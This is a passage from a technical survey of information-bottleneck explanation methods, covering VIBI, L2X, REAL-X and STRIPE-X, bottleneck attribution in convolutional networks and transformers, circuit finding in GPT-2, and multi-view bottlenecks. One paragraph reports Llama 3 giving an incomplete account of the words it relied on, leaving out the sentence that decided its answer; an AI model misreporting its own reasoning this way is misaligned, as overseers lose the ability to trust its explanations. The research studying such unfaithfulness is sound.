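| Reviews, one sentence | 72.7 | 69.3 | 71.1 | 73.1 | 72.9 | 73.4 | 73.4 |
| Reviews, three five-word chunks | 69.4 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.2 | 66.0 | 66.0 |
| Digits, four patches | 65.0 | 65.5 | 65.0 | 77.5 | 71.7 | 68.2 | 68.1 |
| Digits, six patches | 51.1 | 85.8 | 70.6 | 70.1 | 70.8 | 69.0 | 73.0 |
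| Digits, ten patches | 83.5 | 83.5 | 82.4 | 93.3 | 87.5 | 85.4 | 78.2 |

If β controlled a trade-off between compression and prediction, the scores should change fairly steadily along each row. With three five-word chunks, they hardly change while β grows by a factor of 100,000. With six patches, the score jumps from 51.1% to 85.8% at the smallest β. With a uniform reference, the penalty at that β is at most 0.001 × ln 49, or 0.004 nats per draw, far too small to explain a 35-point gain. L2X also did worse with six patches than with four. Differences between training runs are a more likely cause, especially as each figure is the best of three runs.

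At the other end of the range, β = 100 should have made the mask almost independent of the image. A mask that ignores the image and matches the reference has no penalty, and its prediction loss can be kept to ln 10, or 2.3 nats, so the divergence at the optimum is at most 2.3/100, or 0.023 nats. Yet with four soft patches the approximator agreed with the black box 95.3% of the time, the best result for any of VIBI's six values of β. With hard masks it agreed 68.1% of the time. Either training stopped far from the optimum, or the approximator was using the faint traces of unselected patches that soft masks let through.

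### Signalling the answer by position

The explainer receives the whole input and trains together with the approximator. The loss doesn't require the approximator to use the contents of the chunks, so the two networks can learn what researchers call encoding, where the choice of chunk signals the answer.

Suppose an image has two halves, each independently red or blue with equal probability, and a black box answers "yes" when the colours match. The explainer can show only one half (k = 1). The colour of one half doesn't help predict the answer, so the approximator can only guess, and its prediction loss is ln 2, or 0.693 nats. But if the explainer shows the left half whenever the colours match and the right half whenever they differ, the approximator can read the answer from the position alone and reduce its loss to zero. Someone shown a red left half may then conclude that the black box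 answered "yes" because that half was red.

The compression term does penalise this code, because the mask depends on the input. The mask carries ln 2 nats about the image, which adds a penalty of 0.069 nats at β = 0.1, but signalling reduces the prediction loss by 0.693 nats. In general, each nat of signal reduces the prediction loss by up to one nat and adds a penalty of β, so signalling can lower the total loss whenever β is below 1.

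A larger β would deter signalling, but it would also deter honest selection, because the compression term doesn't distinguish between these two uses of the mask. An explainer that moves around the image to find the most informative of 49 patches can incur a penalty of up to ln 49, or 3.9 nats, per draw. With a uniform reference, a confident signaller in the two-halves example receives the same penalty as an explainer that always displays the left half.

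A mask can easily hold such a code. There are 211,876 ways to choose four patches from 49, so the choice can carry 17.7 bits, and identifying a digit takes only 3.3. Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues (2021) prove in *Have We Learned to Explain?* that if the target is a function of the input and has no more classes than the input has features, then methods that train a selector and predictor together, with a penalty for each selected feature, will select at most one feature at the optimum. The position of that feature is enough to identify the class. The first condition suits black-box explanation, because an ordinary classifier always gives the same answer to the same input. When the target is uncertain, different masks can encode different probabilities.

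### Catching the code with random masks

Rationale fidelity can't detect encoding, because it uses the same approximator that learned the code. Jethani and colleagues instead train a separate evaluator, EVAL-X, on random masks that keep each feature with probability ½, regardless of the input. These masks contain no information about the answer, so the evaluator can only learn to predict from the displayed values. They then give it the masks chosen by the method under test.

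Their remedy, REAL-X, builds the same idea into training. Its predictor learns from random masks, and its selector learns to choose features from which that predictor can predict well. They also made BASE-X, a control that is optimised like REAL-X but trains its selector and predictor together. INVASE, an earlier method, also trains the two together but lets the number of features vary. The accuracies on MNIST digits, with the true label as the target, were as follows.

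| Method | With its own predictor | With EVAL-X |
| --- | --- | --- |
| L2X, one pixel | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X recognised 96% of digits from one pixel per image, which is impossible from the pixel's value alone. EVAL-X did about as well as random guessing among ten digits. The gap between BASE-X and REAL-X is more informative because it isolates the effect of joint training.

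The pattern was similar on chest X-rays, where the task was to tell enlarged hearts from normal ones. L2X fell from 75.0% with its own predictor to 54.0% with EVAL-X, and BASE-X fell from 74.3% to 51.7%. Guessing would give about 50%. Two radiologists ranked the four methods on 50 X-rays by whether the selected regions were sufficient for a diagnosis. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and L2X came last with 3.57.

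EVAL-X has a weakness when explanations are very short. Its random masks display half the features on average, and with 49 patches only about one mask in 2.4 billion displays four or fewer. An evaluator trained this way would get almost no training on four-patch explanations, so a low score could reflect that lack of training as well as encoding. Jethani and colleagues checked EVAL-X against 2,048 separately trained models, one for every subset of 11 features, and found only small differences, but an image has far more than 11 features. For VIBI, it would make sense to train the evaluator on random masks that display exactly k chunks, since these are just as independent of the input.

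Jethani and colleagues did not test VIBI, but it uses the same joint training as L2X and blanks out chunks in the same way. Vo and colleagues found that the black box itself often changed its answer when given only the ten words VIBI selected. Encoding would produce this result, but other faults could too.

### Leaving out the feature that decides which others matter

Encoding can also hide part of the reason for a prediction even when the displayed features matter. Jethani and colleagues give the example of predicting death among patients with chest pain. If troponin, a blood marker of heart injury, is abnormal, a heart scan is informative. If it is normal, a chest X-ray may be better. A selector can display the scan or the X-ray and leave out troponin, because the choice of image reveals the troponin result. A doctor reading the explanation would not learn that troponin mattered.

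*Hide&Seek* (Ellinson, Afshar and Cripps, 2026) calls such inputs switch features and shows that blanking makes them easy to hide. Suppose a café's profit depends on different drinks in warm and cold weather. If the selector blanks the temperature to zero only on warm days, the predictor can learn that zero means "warm". The paper's proof covers any feature that matters only through the range its value falls in. If the blank value is fixed and there is a penalty for each selected feature, some selector that hides the feature throughout its most common range has a lower loss than the intended selector.

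In their tests, the sign of one feature determined which of the other features affected the label. The two signs were equally likely, so the proof implies that a selector could omit this feature half the time without losing accuracy. INVASE selected it in about 51% of cases, L2X in about 58%, and REAL-X in all of them. If INVASE had always selected it, the share of important features it found would have risen from 83–90% to at least 99.8%.

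VIBI fixes the number of selected features, k, so it has no per-feature penalty. Leaving out a switch feature therefore has no benefit when k is large enough to include every useful feature, but when k is smaller, it makes room for another feature.

### A definition of encoding, and a test that REAL-X fails

What these cases have in common is that the choice of features adds information beyond their values. Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024), in *Explanations that reveal all through the definition of encoding*, turn this into a definition. Let v be a set of positions, a the values found there and y the label. An explanation encodes if, for some explanations that actually occur,

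q(y | values at v are a, and the method chose v) ≠ q(y | values at v are a).

The right-hand side is the probability of each answer given the selected values, if their positions had been fixed in advance. In the red and blue example, the left-hand side gives the correct answer a probability of 1 and the right-hand side gives it ½. A mask that never changes can't encode the answer, because the choice of v then adds no information.

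Puli and colleagues use the definition to evaluate the tests. In their example, a, b and c are fair bits. The label equals a with probability 0.9 if c is 1, and equals b with probability 0.9 if c is 0. A method that displays a when c is 1 and b when c is 0 encodes, because its choice depends on c, which it doesn't display. ROAR and FRESH, two older tests, measure how well the features left out of an explanation predict the label. Here the omitted features don't predict the label at all, so the encoding method gets a perfect score on both tests.

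EVAL-X does better. Puli and colleagues prove that explanations with the highest possible EVAL-X score never encode, but a method that may display only one bit can't reach that score. They therefore propose STRIPE-X, which penalises the EVAL-X score by subtracting α times the mutual information between the label and the choice of v, given the displayed values. The table gives the example's scores in nats, where higher is better, with α = 20 as in their experiments.

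| Displayed bits | Encodes? | EVAL-X | STRIPE-X |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| c, and whichever of a and b applies | no | −0.33 | −0.33 |
| whichever of a and b applies | yes | −0.44 | −2.48 |
| always a | no | −0.61 | −0.61 |
| always c | no | −0.69 | −0.69 |

EVAL-X ranks the encoding method above both non-encoding one-bit explanations, while STRIPE-X ranks it last. No non-encoding explanation can score below the negative of the label's entropy, which is −0.69 here, so a lower score is a sign of encoding. A higher score doesn't rule out encoding, because the α needed to detect it depends on how strongly a method encodes, and a weak code could still pass at α = 20. STRIPE-X also estimates its extra term with trained networks, and their errors can lower the score of a non-encoding explanation.

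REAL-X fails on this example too. Puli and colleagues built images from four patches, in which a colour patch determined which of two animal pictures set the label. When limited to one patch, REAL-X selected the relevant animal picture and left out the colour patch on every image in the dataset. REAL-X got a perfect score in Ellinson and colleagues' tests, but those tests did not limit the number of features it could select. So training VIBI's approximator on random masks should remove arbitrary position codes, but with a small fixed k, the explainer could still do best by leaving out a feature that determines which other features matter.

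Encoding also occurs without a trained selector. Puli and colleagues asked the language model Llama 3 to judge the sentiment of short film reviews and list every word it had relied on. Each review used one adjective for the writer's day and another for the film, and some ended with an instruction to swap the two. On more than 70% of the reviews, the model listed the adjective that applied to the film but left out the sentence that determined which adjective applied. Its STRIPE-X score was −2.78, well below the threshold of −0.69.

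A related fault affects methods that use the true label to build the explanation. *Don't be fooled* (2023) proves that a subset of features chosen this way can predict the label better than the full input. For example, if the label is a coin toss unrelated to the input, a method that is given the result can encode it in its choice of which position to show. VIBI's explainer receives only the input, so its selection can reveal the black box's answer but nothing that the input doesn't already determine.

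### Replacing blanks, or choosing without looking ahead

Ellinson and colleagues keep joint training but drop the fixed blank. Their method, Hide&Seek, mixes each feature with a value drawn at random from the same feature elsewhere in the data. A hidden temperature then looks like an ordinary temperature, so it can't serve as an agreed signal. Hide&Seek found the switch feature in a median of 100% of cases, and in over 99% even when the features were strongly correlated. It ran in five seconds, while REAL-X took 76.

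The guarantee against leakage requires replacement values that fit the displayed ones, and these are hard to generate. Hide&Seek draws each value independently, so in images a replacement pixel often clashes with its neighbours, and a predictor could learn to detect the mismatch. Ellinson and colleagues' image test used only 3s and 8s and relied on looking at the selected patches, so it doesn't establish whether this leakage occurs.

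*Local Feature Selection without Label or Feature Leakage* (2024) takes a stricter approach that guarantees no leakage. Its selector starts with every feature hidden and reveals features step by step. Each choice depends only on the values already revealed, and the selector can't hide a feature again once it is revealed. The final selection therefore gives no information beyond the revealed values, as Puli and colleagues' definition requires.

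The drawback is that the selector must make its first choice without seeing any of the input. This may be acceptable for tabular data, since a doctor can sensibly check troponin first for every patient. In a film review, the first choice would be a position, such as the twentieth word, which could be any word.

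## What changes when the bottleneck is placed inside the network instead of at the input?

*Restricting the Flow* (Schulz, Sixt and colleagues, 2020) introduced information bottleneck attribution (IBA), which adds noise to one of the black box's hidden layers and uses the remaining layers to make the prediction. Because IBA has no approximator, it avoids a problem in VIBI, where this second network can learn to infer the answer from the choice of mask. However, IBA needs access to the black box's internals, and its scores apply to hidden values that correspond only roughly to parts of the input.

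### Replacing activations with noise

A convolutional network turns an image into a series of progressively coarser grids, with many numbers, called activations, at each location. Write R for one activation at a chosen layer. IBA first estimates its mean μ and standard deviation σ over many images. It then replaces R with

Z = λR + (1 − λ)ε,

where ε is Gaussian noise with the same mean and standard deviation. At λ = 1 the activation passes unchanged, and at λ = 0 the later layers receive pure noise of the usual size. Each activation has its own λ, and the network's weights stay fixed.

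For a given R, Z is Gaussian with mean λR + (1 − λ)μ and standard deviation (1 − λ)σ. IBA compares this distribution with the one for pure noise. If r = (R − μ)/σ is the number of standard deviations between the activation and its mean, the KL divergence in nats is

−ln(1 − λ) + ½[(1 − λ)² + λ²r² − 1].

If an activation is 7, with a mean of 3 and a standard deviation of 2, then r = 2. At λ = 0.9, Z centres on 6.6 with a standard deviation of 0.2, which gives later layers a precise reading. The divergence is 2.30 + 1.13 = 3.43 nats, or 4.9 bits. At λ = 0.1, Z centres on 3.4 with a standard deviation of 1.8, which is hard to tell from pure noise. The divergence is then only 0.03 nats, or 0.04 bits. An activation exactly at its mean still has a divergence of 1.81 nats at λ = 0.9, because learning that an activation is average is informative.

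IBA chooses the values of λ to minimise

cross-entropy of the prediction + β × sum of the divergences.

The second term, averaged over inputs, is an upper bound on I(R;Z), by the argument Alemi and colleagues used. It penalizes the information in the activations, whereas VIBI's compression term penalizes only the information in the positions of the chunks. Passing every activation unchanged would therefore make the penalty infinite.

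To make an attribution map, IBA adds up the divergences at each location and resizes the grid to match the image. In one of Schulz and colleagues' examples, some monkeys' faces score up to 3 bits per pixel, while a tree scores close to zero.

### Fitting one mask, or training a network to predict masks

The per-sample version of IBA fits λ separately for each image. It starts with λ at 0.993 everywhere, so the network behaves almost normally. It then takes ten optimisation steps, each using ten copies of the image with different noise, for a total of 100 passes through the network per explanation. It also blurs λ slightly, because some layers skip positions and would otherwise leave a grid pattern in the map.

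The readout version trains a second network on the whole training set to predict λ from the activations at several depths, so a new image needs no further optimisation.

Schulz and colleagues report how both versions affect ResNet-50, a convolutional network that sorts ImageNet photographs into 1,000 classes. Without a bottleneck, the network classifies 76.0% of the images correctly. In the table, k is the number of activations in the layer.

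| β | Per-sample: divergence per activation | Per-sample: accuracy | Readout: divergence per activation | Readout: accuracy |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.1/k | 0.525 | 96.3% | 0.628 | 75.6% |
| 1/k | 0.248 | 100% | 0.222 | 73.5% |
| 10/k | 0.098 | 98.4% | 0.079 | 66.0% |
| 100/k | 0.019 | 42.7% | 0.023 | 30.2% |

The per-sample version makes the network far more accurate, which an explanation shouldn't do. Schulz and colleagues attribute this to the mask suppressing evidence against the target. The target here was the correct label, so on many images the mask turned a wrong answer into a right one. For those images, the map shows how the network could have reached the right answer but reveals little about why it gave the wrong one. Using the network's own output as the target would fix that, but the mask could still suppress evidence against that output. The readout network predicts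 λ without access to the label, and it hardly improves the accuracy at any β.

The table also makes it harder to read the bit counts as literal amounts of information. The chosen layer of ResNet-50 has 28 × 28 × 512 = 401,408 activations, so 0.098 nats each adds up to about 39,000 nats, or 57,000 bits. Naming one of 1,000 classes takes about ten bits. Part of the excess must come from treating the activations as independent, which counts information they share more than once. We can't tell from the bound how much of the rest is superfluous information that the mask failed to remove.

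### Results on ResNet-50 and VGG-16

Schulz and colleagues compared IBA with ten baselines on ResNet-50 and on VGG-16, an older convolutional network. One test used 11,849 ImageNet photographs in which a box around the object covers less than a third of the image. If the box contains n pixels, a method's score is the share of its n highest-ranked pixels that fall inside the box.

The degradation test replaces tiles of the image with a constant value, once starting from the highest-scored tiles and once from the lowest. If the map is good, the network's confidence drops quickly in the first case and slowly in the second. The map's score is the area between the two confidence curves. The table gives the results for tiles of 14 by 14 pixels.

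| Method | Box, ResNet-50 | Box, VGG-16 | Degradation, ResNet-50 | Degradation, VGG-16 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| IBA per-sample, β = 10/k | 0.620 | 0.593 | 0.571 | 0.585 |
| IBA readout, β = 10/k | 0.484 | 0.437 | 0.536 | 0.536 |
| GuidedGrad-CAM | 0.468 | 0.419 | 0.577 | 0.576 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.465 | 0.399 | 0.541 | 0.517 |
| Guided backpropagation | 0.388 | 0.373 | 0.515 | 0.493 |
| Random scores | 0.167 | 0.167 | 0.000 | 0.000 |

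Grad-CAM weights the activations of the last convolutional layer by their gradients, guided backpropagation changes how gradients pass back to the pixels, and GuidedGrad-CAM combines the two. The best baseline for bounding boxes on VGG-16 was a version of layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which also modifies the backward pass and scored 0.441. Per-sample IBA beat the best baseline by 0.152 on both networks.

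IBA's lead in the degradation test is much smaller, and on ResNet-50, GuidedGrad-CAM was slightly ahead. Schulz and colleagues tuned IBA's settings on the degradation score but used the published settings for the baselines, which could account for differences this small.

The bounding-box result is too large to explain that way, but it measures how well a map picks out the labelled object, not how faithful the map is to the network. A network may recognise a locomotive by its tracks, as Schulz and colleagues point out, and a faithful map would then score badly because the tracks lie outside the box.

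The third test checks whether the maps depend on what the network has learned. It replaces the network's weights with random numbers, layer by layer from the output backwards, and compares the new maps with the originals. Randomising only the last layer reduced the similarity of IBA's maps by about 0.4, on a scale where identical maps score 1. The maps from guided backpropagation and LRP stayed similar even after much of the network was random, so they can't be faithful explanations of what it had learned. IBA passes this test, but a map can depend on the weights and still be wrong.

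### What a score of zero guarantees

Unlike most attribution methods, IBA guarantees that if a region's divergence is zero, the prediction does not need information from that region. Zero divergence means the later layers receive noise there that does not depend on the image, so if they still give the prediction, they do it without the region. Schulz and colleagues add that the network may still use the region when no noise is present.

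If a photograph shows two similar dogs, either one may be enough for the answer "dog", so the mask can keep one and replace the other with noise. The second dog then scores zero, although the unaltered network may use both. If a user also covers the first dog, they will find that the second was relevant. Schulz and colleagues acknowledge that the per-sample version may discard evidence when an image contains several instances of an object, and that its maps vary slightly from run to run.

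The guarantee also requires that the network still makes the same prediction with the noise added. At β = 1000/k or more, the mask removes everything and the probability of the correct class falls to zero. The map is then blank, even though some regions are necessary. A map should therefore be reported with the probability that the network gives the predicted class under the noise.

In practice the scores are seldom exactly zero, and the paper's abstract extends the guarantee to regions "scored close to zero". Together, though, many small scores can add up to enough information to identify the class. If 700 of the 784 locations in ResNet-50's layer scored 0.02 bits each, they could carry 14 bits in total, which would be enough. The true amount may be much lower, but the bound no longer rules out 14 bits.

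### From hidden locations back to pixels

The guarantee covers locations in a hidden layer rather than pixels in the input. In VGG-16, Schulz and colleagues put the bottleneck at a layer with a 28-by-28 grid of locations. The map assigns each location's score to a square of 8 by 8 pixels, but the activations at that location depend on a patch of 60 by 60 pixels. Away from the edges, each pixel influences between 49 and 64 locations. A pixel in a square that scores zero may therefore still matter, because its content can reach the output through neighbouring locations.

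Applying IBA to an earlier layer would make the patches smaller, but this works badly. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2021) explain in *Fine-Grained Neural Network Explanation by Identifying Input Features with Predictive Information* that the Gaussian reference suits deep layers but fits early ones poorly, so the divergence overestimates the information and the mask removes too much. In their example of a broom photograph, the map at VGG-16's first layer spreads the information almost evenly, and the broom largely disappears.

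InputIBA uses a deep layer to guide a bottleneck on the pixels. It first runs ordinary IBA on the deep layer. It then trains two competing networks to find a noisy version of the input that produces the same distribution of activations in that layer as the noise from the first step did. One network generates the input noise, and the other is trained to distinguish the resulting activations from the desired ones. Finally, InputIBA fits a mask Λ on the pixels, using the noisy input to build the reference distribution.

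The new reference lowers the divergence for keeping pixels that the deep layer has already marked as useful. For example, a pixel two standard deviations from its mean, kept at Λ = 0.9, has a divergence of 3.43 nats if the second step gave it a weight of 0, the same as in the earlier example. The divergence falls to 0.73 nats at a weight of 0.9 and to zero at a weight of 1, although the pixel passes almost unchanged. The upper bound on mutual information requires a reference that doesn't depend on the input, but this reference does. So InputIBA produces sharper maps, but a low divergence no longer supports IBA's guarantee.

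Zhang and colleagues scored how well each map fit the box around the object, penalising attribution outside it. On 1,000 images, InputIBA scored 0.476 and IBA scored 0.356. Guided backpropagation tied for second at 0.421, even though it had failed the weight-randomisation check. A good box score is therefore weak evidence that a map explains the network.

Zhang and colleagues also inserted and deleted pixels in order of their scores, and InputIBA beat all the baselines on ImageNet. In a stricter test on CIFAR-10's small photographs, they removed the top-scored pixels and retrained the network so that it could adapt to the missing pixels. Grad-CAM and a method that looks for smooth masks did slightly better than InputIBA until the researchers smoothed its maps too. InputIBA takes 24 seconds to produce one map on VGG-16.

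Moving the bottleneck to the input also makes the method usable on networks without a spatial grid. In the published example from a recurrent network that classified film reviews, ordinary IBA gave every word a high score, because the network's hidden state at each word also contains information about the words before it. InputIBA picked out a few relevant words.

### Text and vision transformers

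A transformer splits its input into tokens (words, parts of words or image patches) and keeps a separate set of activations for each. Attention mixes information across tokens at every layer, so the link between a hidden position and its original token weakens with depth, much like the link between a grid location and a pixel.

In *Inserting Information Bottlenecks for Attribution in Transformers*, Jiang, Tang and colleagues (2020) applied IBA to the language model BERT, adding up the divergences for each token. They removed the top-scored 11% of tokens from the original input and measured the drop in the target class's probability, in percentage points. They compared IBA with methods including LIME and integrated gradients, which averages gradients over a series of inputs between a blank one and the real one.

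| Texts | IBA | Integrated gradients | LIME | Random |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Film reviews (IMDB) | 22.9 | 9.0 | 3.8 | 1.1 |
| Sentence pairs (MNLI, matched) | 37.4 | 22.6 | 24.4 | 10.6 |
| Sentence pairs (RTE) | 5.9 | 4.3 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| News (AG News) | 2.9 | 3.6 | 3.3 | 0.8 |

IBA was well ahead on the film reviews and MNLI, and slightly behind on the news data. The test removes real tokens and runs the original model, so it shows that the hidden positions still correspond to useful words. But the result depends on the layer. These figures are for a bottleneck after layer 9 of 12, and Jiang and colleagues found that layers 1, 8 and 9 gave the most meaningful scores on the reviews. They compared the layers on test examples, which may have inflated the final figures.

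In vision transformers, choosing the layer is even harder. Hong, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Comprehensive Information Bottleneck for Unveiling Universal Attribution to Interpret Vision Transformers*, ran IBA at several layers on the same picture. One layer highlighted a barrel, another the top of the wheels and a third the bottom. The layer with the best scores varied from image to image, and no layer was best overall.

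CoIBA puts bottlenecks in many layers, layers 4 to 12 in a standard-sized model, and gives each token a single λ that applies in all of them. In ordinary IBA, attention in later layers can restore information to a token that received noise in one layer. In CoIBA, a token with λ = 0 is replaced by noise again in every targeted layer. If the model still makes the same prediction, that token's activations were unnecessary in all of those layers, which is a stronger conclusion than IBA supports.

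CoIBA penalises only the information that passes the first bottleneck. For a fixed λ, the data processing inequality ensures that the last bottleneck contains no more information about the original activations than the first does, so this penalty limits what gets through. Hong and colleagues instead justify it by arguing that the information shared between successive bottlenecks can only shrink. That isn't true in general, because a later layer can copy noise that an earlier bottleneck added, and that noise then counts as shared information.

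On 6,000 ImageNet photographs with a standard-sized vision transformer, CoIBA had a deletion score of 13.0, compared with 17.2 for IBA (lower is better). Its insertion score was 62.6, compared with 59.1 for IBA (higher is better). CoIBA also came first on FunnyBirds, a benchmark that provides the correct attributions. IBA had to use the sixth layer for every image. Averaging IBA's maps over several layers closed part of the gap with CoIBA, mainly on images that the model classified with confidence.

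The original procedure is still used on newer models. *TIB* (2026) runs it on the image–text model CLIP, with five copies of each input and ten steps.

### Finding circuits in language models

The same noise can show which parts of a model matter, instead of which parts of an input. A circuit is a small set of a model's components that accounts for its behaviour on a task. *IBCircuit* (Bian, Niu and colleagues, 2025) looks for circuits in the language model GPT-2 by giving one λ to each attention head, a component that moves information between tokens. A second version gives one λ to each connection between components. The values are shared across all the sentences of a task, so the result explains how the model does the task rather than how it handled one sentence.

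IBCircuit trains against the model's own output distribution, so it avoids IBA's problem with wrong predictions. After training, it keeps the heads or connections with the highest λ. Other methods usually require corrupted sentences designed for each task, but IBCircuit needs these only for evaluation.

Its compression term is harder to interpret than IBA's. The published formula adds the signals from all the components before squaring, so two heads with strong but opposite signals can cancel out. The penalty therefore doesn't give a number of bits for each head.

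One test task was to complete sentences such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with the right name. On this task, IBCircuit was better than three other automatic methods at recovering the circuit that earlier researchers had found by hand. On a second task, completing "The war lasted from the year 1741 to the year 17" with a later year, it did worse than ACDC, which removes connections one at a time. Bian and colleagues suggest that this task is harder for IBCircuit because it has many acceptable answers. When they selected connections instead of heads, IBCircuit beat the baselines on both tasks.

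Removing the compression term from IBCircuit's training made it only slightly worse on the names task, while training with that term alone made it much worse. As with VIBI and L2X, most of the performance comes from requiring the explanation to reproduce the model's output.

Zheng, He and colleagues (2026) later tested circuits on GPT-2, Llama 3.2 1B and Qwen 3 1.7B in *S^3martCirc*, and found that IBCircuit did substantially worse than their own method. They removed the circuit from the model and measured how much accuracy fell, whereas Bian and colleagues had kept the circuit and disabled everything else. A circuit can pass Bian and colleagues' test but fail the removal test if the model has spare components that do the same job. The new method also trains by keeping the circuit and masking the rest, so the removal test doesn't obviously favour it, but its training uses the correct answers.

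Other work attaches a bottleneck to a model without restricting what flows through the model. *VIB-Probe* (Zhang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate bottleneck network on the attention heads of frozen vision-language models to detect hallucinations, statements that don't match the picture. Because this network is trained to predict a hallucination label, it finds information that is present in the heads but that the model may not use. Testing whether the model uses it requires intervening on the model, which VIB-Probe does in a second step by weakening the heads that contribute most to the detector's warning.

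### Building the bottleneck in during training

Methods that add noise to a finished model, including the readout version of IBA, share a basic problem because the model being explained was never trained with the noise. IBA matches the mean and variance of each activation only when it replaces the activation completely. At λ = ½, with the same λ for every image, Z has half the variance of R. Independent noise also destroys the usual relationships between neighbouring activations. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) counts an attribution as faithful only if the model has been trained on the altered states that define it.

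This affects high scores more than zero scores. If the network gives the same answer despite strange noise in a region, it doesn't need that region to reach the answer. But a region may get a high score because noise there disrupts the network, even if the region contains little evidence for the answer.

*From independent patches to coordinated attention* (Murphy, 2026) avoids the mismatch by training a small vision transformer with the bottlenecks already in place. Each of the model's 36 attention heads has a bottleneck, and the loss is the ordinary classification loss plus β times the total divergence. Image patches can exchange information only through attention, so the divergence puts an upper limit on how much they exchange.

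On a 100-class subset of ImageNet, the model classified 69.2% of images correctly without attention and 78.2% with ordinary attention. With about one nat of information for every ten patches, accuracy was one to two percentage points above the no-attention figure, and about one nat per patch added roughly two more. With β = 0, accuracy was within about a point of the model with ordinary attention, so the added components themselves reduce accuracy slightly.

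A stronger penalty shuts down more heads. All 36 were active at β = 0.01, 14 at β = 1, four at β = 4 and only one at β = 10. With a single active head, Murphy could work out what it does. It appeared to signal that a patch belonged to a repeated pattern, and a similar head emerged in all three training runs. To check this, he copied patches to 4, 16 or 64 other places in 1,024 images, and the head's output shifted further with more copies.

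This tests an explanation more directly than a box score does, but Murphy altered the model in order to explain it, so the explanation doesn't show how an ordinary vision transformer reaches its decisions, even where the two models give the same answers. Each value of β also needs its own training run. Murphy notes that a wide gap remains between the sparse models he could interpret and those that approach ordinary accuracy.

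## What problem does a multi-view information bottleneck solve, and when does it fail?

The bottlenecks described so far have a target, usually the true label or a black box's output. Most data comes with neither. Someone with a million unlabelled photographs may want compact codes for later tasks, but they can't compute the superfluous information, I(X;Z|Y), without a label Y.

Compressing anyway is risky. Federici and colleagues prove that whenever one code retains less information about the input than another, the fuller code helps predict some label that the smaller one doesn't help predict at all. In the three-bit image from the first section, the code (s, b) is useless for predicting n, so calling n "noise" assumes that the task doesn't depend on it.

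Federici and colleagues use a second view of the same thing, such as a sketch of the object in a photograph, to supply the missing assumption. Each view serves as the target for the other, and the method treats whatever they don't share as superfluous.

### Using each view as the other's target

Write V₁ and V₂ for the views and Z₁ and Z₂ for their codes. Each encoder receives only its own view. The information in Z₁ splits in the same way as before, with V₂ in place of the label:

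I(V₁;Z₁) = I(V₁;Z₁|V₂) + I(V₂;Z₁).

The second term is what Z₁ shares with the other view, and the first is what comes from V₁ alone. Neither involves a label.

Discarding the first part is safe under an assumption called mutual redundancy:

I(Y;V₁|V₂) = 0 and I(Y;V₂|V₁) = 0.

Given either view, the other adds nothing about the label. Federici and colleagues then use the inequality

I(V₁;Y|Z₁) ≤ I(V₁;V₂|Z₁) + I(V₁;Y|V₂).

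The left side is the label information the code has lost. The first term on the right is zero if Z₁ is sufficient for V₂, and the second is zero under mutual redundancy. When both are zero, the code is also sufficient for the label, even though training didn't use the label. The inequality also covers views that are only nearly redundant. If V₁ has 0.1 bits about the label that V₂ lacks, a code that is sufficient for V₂ loses at most 0.1 bits about the label.

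Suppose each view is a three-bit image and the label is the shape s. The table shows the minimal sufficient code for the other view, depending on which bits the two views share.

| Shared by the views | Code | Total information | About the label | Superfluous for the label |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| s, b and n | (s, b, n) | 3 bits | 1 bit | 2 bits |
| s and b | (s, b) | 2 bits | 1 bit | 1 bit |
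| s | s | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0 bits |
| b | b | 1 bit | 0 bits | 1 bit |

If the two views are identical, the method has nothing to discard. If they share only the shape, the result is the same as that of a bottleneck trained on the label. In the last row, mutual redundancy does not hold, and the code keeps no information about the label. The best pair of views therefore shares what the task needs and as little else as possible, but checking this requires knowing the task.

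Mutual redundancy also doesn't extend easily to three views. Federici and colleagues give an example with three independent fair bits, where the label is 1 if the first and third bits differ. The first and second bits are mutually redundant because neither helps predict the label, even when the other is known. The second and third are mutually redundant for the same reason. But the first and third together determine the label, so they are not mutually redundant.

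### The loss, and one training step

The objective rewards I(V₂;Z₁), penalises I(V₁;Z₁|V₂), and does the same for Z₂ with the views swapped. Neither term is practical to compute, so Federici and colleagues replace both with bounds.

Because the second encoder computes Z₂ from V₂, I(Z₁;Z₂) can't exceed I(Z₁;V₂), which gives a floor under the reward. The penalty equals an average KL divergence from p(z₁|v₁) to the distribution of Z₁ that one would expect from seeing V₂ alone. That distribution is unknown, so the second encoder's output takes its place, much as a fixed reference replaces p(z) in the loss of Alemi and colleagues. The substitution can only raise the average, which gives a ceiling. The resulting loss is

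−I(Z₁;Z₂) + β × D,

where D averages KL(p(z₁|v₁)‖p(z₂|v₂)) and KL(p(z₂|v₂)‖p(z₁|v₁)) over all pairs. D is zero only if the two encoders give the same distribution for both views of every object, which they can do only by ignoring whatever the views don't share.

A third network, the critic, helps estimate I(Z₁;Z₂). It scores pairs of codes and learns to give higher scores to pairs from the same object. One common estimator, InfoNCE, takes a batch of N objects and converts the scores into the probability that each of the N candidates for Z₂ is the correct partner for a given Z₁. The estimate is ln N plus the average log-probability of the correct partner, so it cannot exceed ln N.

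In one training step, the encoders turn a batch of paired views into random Gaussian codes, as in Alemi and colleagues' method. The critic then scores the matched and mismatched pairs. D follows directly from the codes' means and spreads. Finally, a gradient step updates both encoders and the critic.

Suppose a batch contains a cat and an apple, each code is a single number, and every spread is 0.5. The cat's photograph has a mean of 1.0 and its sketch has a mean of 0.6. When the spreads are equal, the divergence is the squared distance between the means divided by twice the squared spread, so the cat's divergence is 0.16/0.5 = 0.32 nats. If the apple's means are −0.9 and −0.8, its divergence is 0.02 nats, and D, the average of the two, is 0.17. If the critic scores matched pairs 2 and mismatched pairs 0, each correct partner has a probability of 0.88, and the InfoNCE estimate is 0.57 nats.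 At β = 1, the loss is −0.57 + 0.17 = −0.40.

Two encoders that always output the same fixed code would have a loss of zero, which is worse than the negative loss that informative codes can reach. But early in training the critic is still random and its estimate of the information the codes share is close to zero, so a fixed code can have the lower loss. Federici and colleagues found that starting with a large β made the encoders collapse in this way, so they start with a tiny β, such as 0.0001, and raise it gradually.

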